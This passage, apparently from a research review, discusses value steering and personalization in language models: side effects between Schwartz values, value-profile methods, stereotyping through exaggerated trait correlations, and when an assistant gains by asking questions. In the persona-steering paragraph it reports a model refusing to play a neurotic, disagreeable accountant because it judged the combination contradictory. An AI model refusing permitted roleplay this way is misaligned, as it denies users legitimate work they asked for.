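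Chen and Shen (2026) propose two measures of such side effects in *Value Alignment Tax*. The first divides the average change in each non-target value by the change in the target value. If training raises tradition, the target, by 0.5 and lowers novelty by 0.2, the side effect on novelty is −0.4 per unit of gain in tradition. The second measures how strongly the changes in different values go together across thousands of judgments about everyday situations.

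Chen and Shen report that interventions with similar gains can differ on the second measure. But in their prompting tests on four models, that measure stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 while the gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83. If the formula leaves out each value's correlation with itself, a score of 0.11 implies a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the changes in two values. Conformity, tradition and security were often the most connected, which fits the value circle, but correlations this weak are limited evidence for it.

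Larger side effects appear when a prompt sets several values at once. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) gave ten models value targets from −2 ("strongly rejects") to +2 ("strongly values"). Another model then scored each response by ranking it against texts with known scores. This method was more stable than asking for a score directly. Different models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value in 29 percent of cases with rankings, compared with 48 percent with direct scores.

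When a prompt named two similar values, their effects roughly added up. When the values were opposed, the models tended to favor one at the expense of the other. When told to reject both conformity and hedonism, for example, they often lowered one sharply and barely changed the other. With five values at once, the one set to +2 largely determined the result. If universalism was at +2, conformity could fall even when its target was positive, so a user who asked for a lot of universalism and a little conformity might get less conformity than if they had asked for nothing.

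Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5 percent of the data in an American opinion survey, then used them to predict each group's most common answers. They compared the profiles with a prompt that only named the group and with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses separately trained models to steer another model.

| Model | Group name only | Modular Pluralism | Value profile |
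|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 39.3% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 43.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 47.7% | 59.1% |

Using the profiles instead of the group name improved results by 2 to 5 points. But the profiles contained information from the group's own answers, so the gain may come from that extra information rather than from describing it as values.

*VALUEFLOW* mainly measures interference between values. In *VISA*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) try to limit this interference. Their system leaves the original language model unchanged and adds a second model that rewrites its answers. A detector scores the original answer on Schwartz's ten values, and the user's instruction shifts some of those scores to produce a target. The rewriter earns a reward for matching the target and for preserving the answer's meaning. Because the target covers all ten values, the rewriter loses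 reward if raising tradition also pushes benevolence below its target.

| Method | Meaning preserved | Match with target values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, simple prompt | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| VISA (Qwen3-4B after training) | 0.87 | 0.71 |

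VISA's advantage is that it preserves meaning. It matches the target values about as well as GPT-4o and less well than Gemini. Cosine similarity, the measure of this match, can stay high even when a value the user wanted disappears. If the target is 1 for tradition, 0.5 for benevolence and 0 for everything else, an answer with the right amount of tradition and no benevolence still scores 0.89. An average of 0.71 therefore doesn't rule out large side effects.

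Chen, Ji and colleagues also tested whether VISA could protect a model's values during unrelated training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on math problems shifted its answers on subjects such as religion, authority and gender roles. VISA rewrote the training examples to fit different value profiles and searched for a profile that improved math without changing those answers. This cut the shift by 43 percent and left math accuracy almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (57.6 versus 57.7 percent). The test used four cultural scales, so it doesn't show what happened to each of the ten values.

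### The traditional user who likes novelty

A wrong inference about the user's values can do as much harm as side effects on what the assistant expresses. Suppose the user in the opening case is two standard deviations above average on tradition. With a correlation of −0.3, the assistant again predicts −0.6, this time for novelty. But this user loves new experiences, and their real score is +1. The squared error is 1.6², or 2.56, compared with 1 if the assistant had treated them as average.

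Only about 5 percent of users this traditional score +1 or higher on novelty, so the prediction rule still works well on average. For this user, however, the rule consistently underestimates how much they value novelty, so the assistant keeps suggesting the familiar hotel, the usual restaurant and the job close to home. If the assistant rarely suggests anything new, it has few chances to learn that the user would choose a new option.

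Exaggerating the correlation makes this worse but barely changes average accuracy. If the assistant assumes a correlation of −0.39 instead of −0.3, the average squared error across all users rises from 0.91 to 0.92, but the error for the traditional user who likes novelty rises from 2.56 to 3.17.

Language models seem to exaggerate correlations between human traits. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave 14 models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and had the models predict their answers to six others, on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and personality. In the predictions of models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlations between traits were 1.19 to 1.39 times as strong as among the students, after correction for measurement error. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) calls the same pattern "structural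 amplification" and reports that models that amplify more also predict people better.

This doesn't prove that the individual predictions are too extreme. If an assistant predicts novelty by multiplying each person's tradition score by −0.3, its predictions are the best possible from tradition alone. Yet they correlate with tradition at −1, because they leave out everything else that affects how much people like novelty. Reasonable predictions can therefore still produce a stereotype, since all equally traditional users get the same predicted novelty score, even those who love novelty.

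One remedy is for the assistant to keep a range of plausible scores instead of a single guess. In this example, the range is centered on −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.95, so a score of +1 is unlikely but possible. Suppose the user then says they love visiting new places, and the assistant treats this as a reading of +1 with an error variance of 0.5. Its estimate rises to 0.43, and a second such remark raises it to 0.66. Direct evidence can quickly override the stereotype if the assistant weights it properly.

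*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were on average 9.7 percent less steerable toward personas with unusual combinations of traits. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the combination was contradictory.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the power grid's stability. The paper's method trains a compact representation of a person to stay close to that person's real answers over several rounds of dialogue. Across seven survey topics, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 28.8 to 40.7 percent. But the baseline had only a description of the person, without the extra rounds or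 training, so the gain may have little to do with unusual combinations of views. On religion, the topic closest to tradition, accuracy fell slightly, from 19.2 to 18.5 percent.

### When a question is worth asking

The simplest way to find out whether a traditional user likes novelty is to ask. A question is useful if the answer could change the assistant's advice. Suppose the user is choosing between a familiar holiday and a new destination, and the new one is better for them by an amount equal to their novelty score. If the assistant estimates that score at −0.6, it would recommend the familiar holiday without asking. Asking would reverse that advice for about 26 percent of users this traditional. The average benefit of asking, across all such users, is 0.15 standard deviations of novelty. For users with an average regard for tradition, the assistant would have no basis for choosing between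 the holidays, and the average benefit of asking would be 0.38.

The assistant would learn almost nothing from another question about tradition, because it already knows that the user values tradition highly. It should ask about novelty if the expected benefit outweighs the bother of answering. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) formalizes this trade-off. In its model, a user's satisfaction depends on how many questions they answer and how close the result comes to what they want, and the assistant guesses the answers to any questions it doesn't ask.

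Recent systems use correlations between preferences to choose questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, which uses complete profiles of earlier users to learn which preferences go together. It then asks a new user the question whose answer should reveal the most about the rest of their profile. The preferences concern how to explain an answer, such as with humor or formal definitions, and the users are simulated. The table shows how much of the possible benefit from personalization each method achieved after five questions.

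| Method | Medicine | Math | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE beat the average user's profile by only 4 to 6 points, so here too the average profile accounts for most of the performance. When Bose, Li and colleagues removed the learned correlations, asking questions barely improved on the average profile. Choosing the questions well mattered less than the correlations did. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24 percent of the gap between the average profile and the best possible result, compared with 21 percent for random questions.

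*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on real answers to the World Values Survey from 848 people in the United States and Britain. VISTA describes each person with 32 numbers, selects questions that should help predict the person's other answers, and stops when further questions are unlikely to help much. It stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94 percent of the improvement it would have gained from asking them all. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, achieved at most 42 percent. On a smaller survey about opinions and beliefs, the two methods performed about equally well.

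The 94 percent is a share of what the full questionnaire could reveal about other answers, so it doesn't mean that eight questions capture 94 percent of a person's values.

A system that looks for broadly informative questions may also miss the question that matters for a particular decision. In the opening case, asking the user about helping people abroad might reveal little about their other values, so CAPE could rank that question low, even though it is the obvious one to ask before advising on the foreign charity. VISTA's approach suits this case better because the developer can choose which answers it tries to predict.

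Other researchers train models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) removes answers from a user's profile one at a time and trains a model to ask questions that recover them. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions about investment preferences and reports better early recommendations for simulated investors.

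### Three ways to handle correlations

An assistant could treat values as independent, assume its user's values fit the value circle, or learn the correlations between values from the people it serves.

Treating values as independent avoids stereotyping, because the assistant never takes a user's regard for tradition as evidence against a love of novelty. It also does little harm when correlations are as weak as −0.3. It does more harm when the assistant has to estimate many preferences from a few answers, as CAPE's results without correlations show.

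The value circle is available before an assistant has any users. Yeste and Rosso tested it as a guide for their classifier, which identifies values in sentences. Building the circle into training helped no more than a random ordering of the 19 values did. They also applied it after training, making the classifier more likely to report neighboring values together and less likely to report opposing ones together. This made the reported values fit the circle better but did not improve accuracy. A random ordering did not improve the fit, but the improvement is partly expected because the method was built to increase agreement with the circle, which is what the test measured.

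Their version of the circle has only a small effect. With a penalty of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, a classifier that normally assigns the novelty label at a probability of 50 percent would need about 55 percent if it had already assigned tradition. A sentence that clearly expresses both would still get both labels. A penalty this small, applied to users, would do little harm to the traditional user who likes novelty, but it would also provide little help. A stronger version would be risky because the relations between neighboring values differ so much between countries.

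Learning correlations from an assistant's own users avoids relying on correlations from another country, but it can reintroduce the pooling problem. Suppose tradition and novelty correlate at −0.5 among 80 percent of users and at +0.5 among the rest. If both groups have the same averages and spread, the overall correlation is −0.3. Using it to predict one value from the other lowers the average squared error from 1, the error when the values are treated as independent, to 0.91. This average improvement hides a loss for the smaller group, whose error rises to 1.39 while the larger group's falls to 0.79.

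Developers could catch this by measuring errors separately for different groups and for people whose answers don't fit the general pattern well. Xu and colleagues suggest asking such people more questions. Their results also show that personalization can hurt conventional users. On the smaller survey, VISTA improved accuracy overall but lowered it by 3.7 points for people who held the majority view on a question, because it sometimes steered the model away from an answer that was already right.

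An assistant could start by treating values as nearly independent, then rely more on learned correlations as evidence grows that these correlations help each group. The circle would be most useful at the start, for suggesting which values to ask about.

### Whether to preserve human trade-offs

An assistant could copy the trade-offs found across people, so that raising tradition lowers novelty, or it could let users set each value separately. The main argument for separate settings is that a correlation across people doesn't give any one person a reason to care less about either value. When the two conflict, as when a village festival and a trip abroad fall on the same weekend, the user will have to choose between them anyway. But a wedding toast can both honor family customs and surprise the guests, so lowering novelty in advance would needlessly give up the surprise.

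Few people would want to adjust ten or nineteen controls, and some links between values are welcome. Someone who asks for more tradition may also expect more deference to elders. Chen and Shen's measure penalizes every unintended change in another value, even one the user would like, so minimizing the penalty could remove links that users want.

Models may also be unable to express every combination of values that separate controls let users choose. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that one strong setting can override several weaker ones, so an interface would need to show users the values the assistant expresses as well as the ones they requested. Some combinations, such as high power with no benevolence, could be harmful, and Xu and colleagues warn that steering toward a user's values may reinforce harmful views.

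One compromise is to use correlations only to infer values that a user hasn't set. Turning up tradition could then lower the assistant's estimate of how much the user values novelty, but would never change a novelty setting the user had chosen. Bose, Li and colleagues recommend letting users correct what a system has inferred and telling them when a response relies on such inferences. The traditional user could then see that the assistant had assumed they dislike novelty, and correct that assumption before asking about the job.
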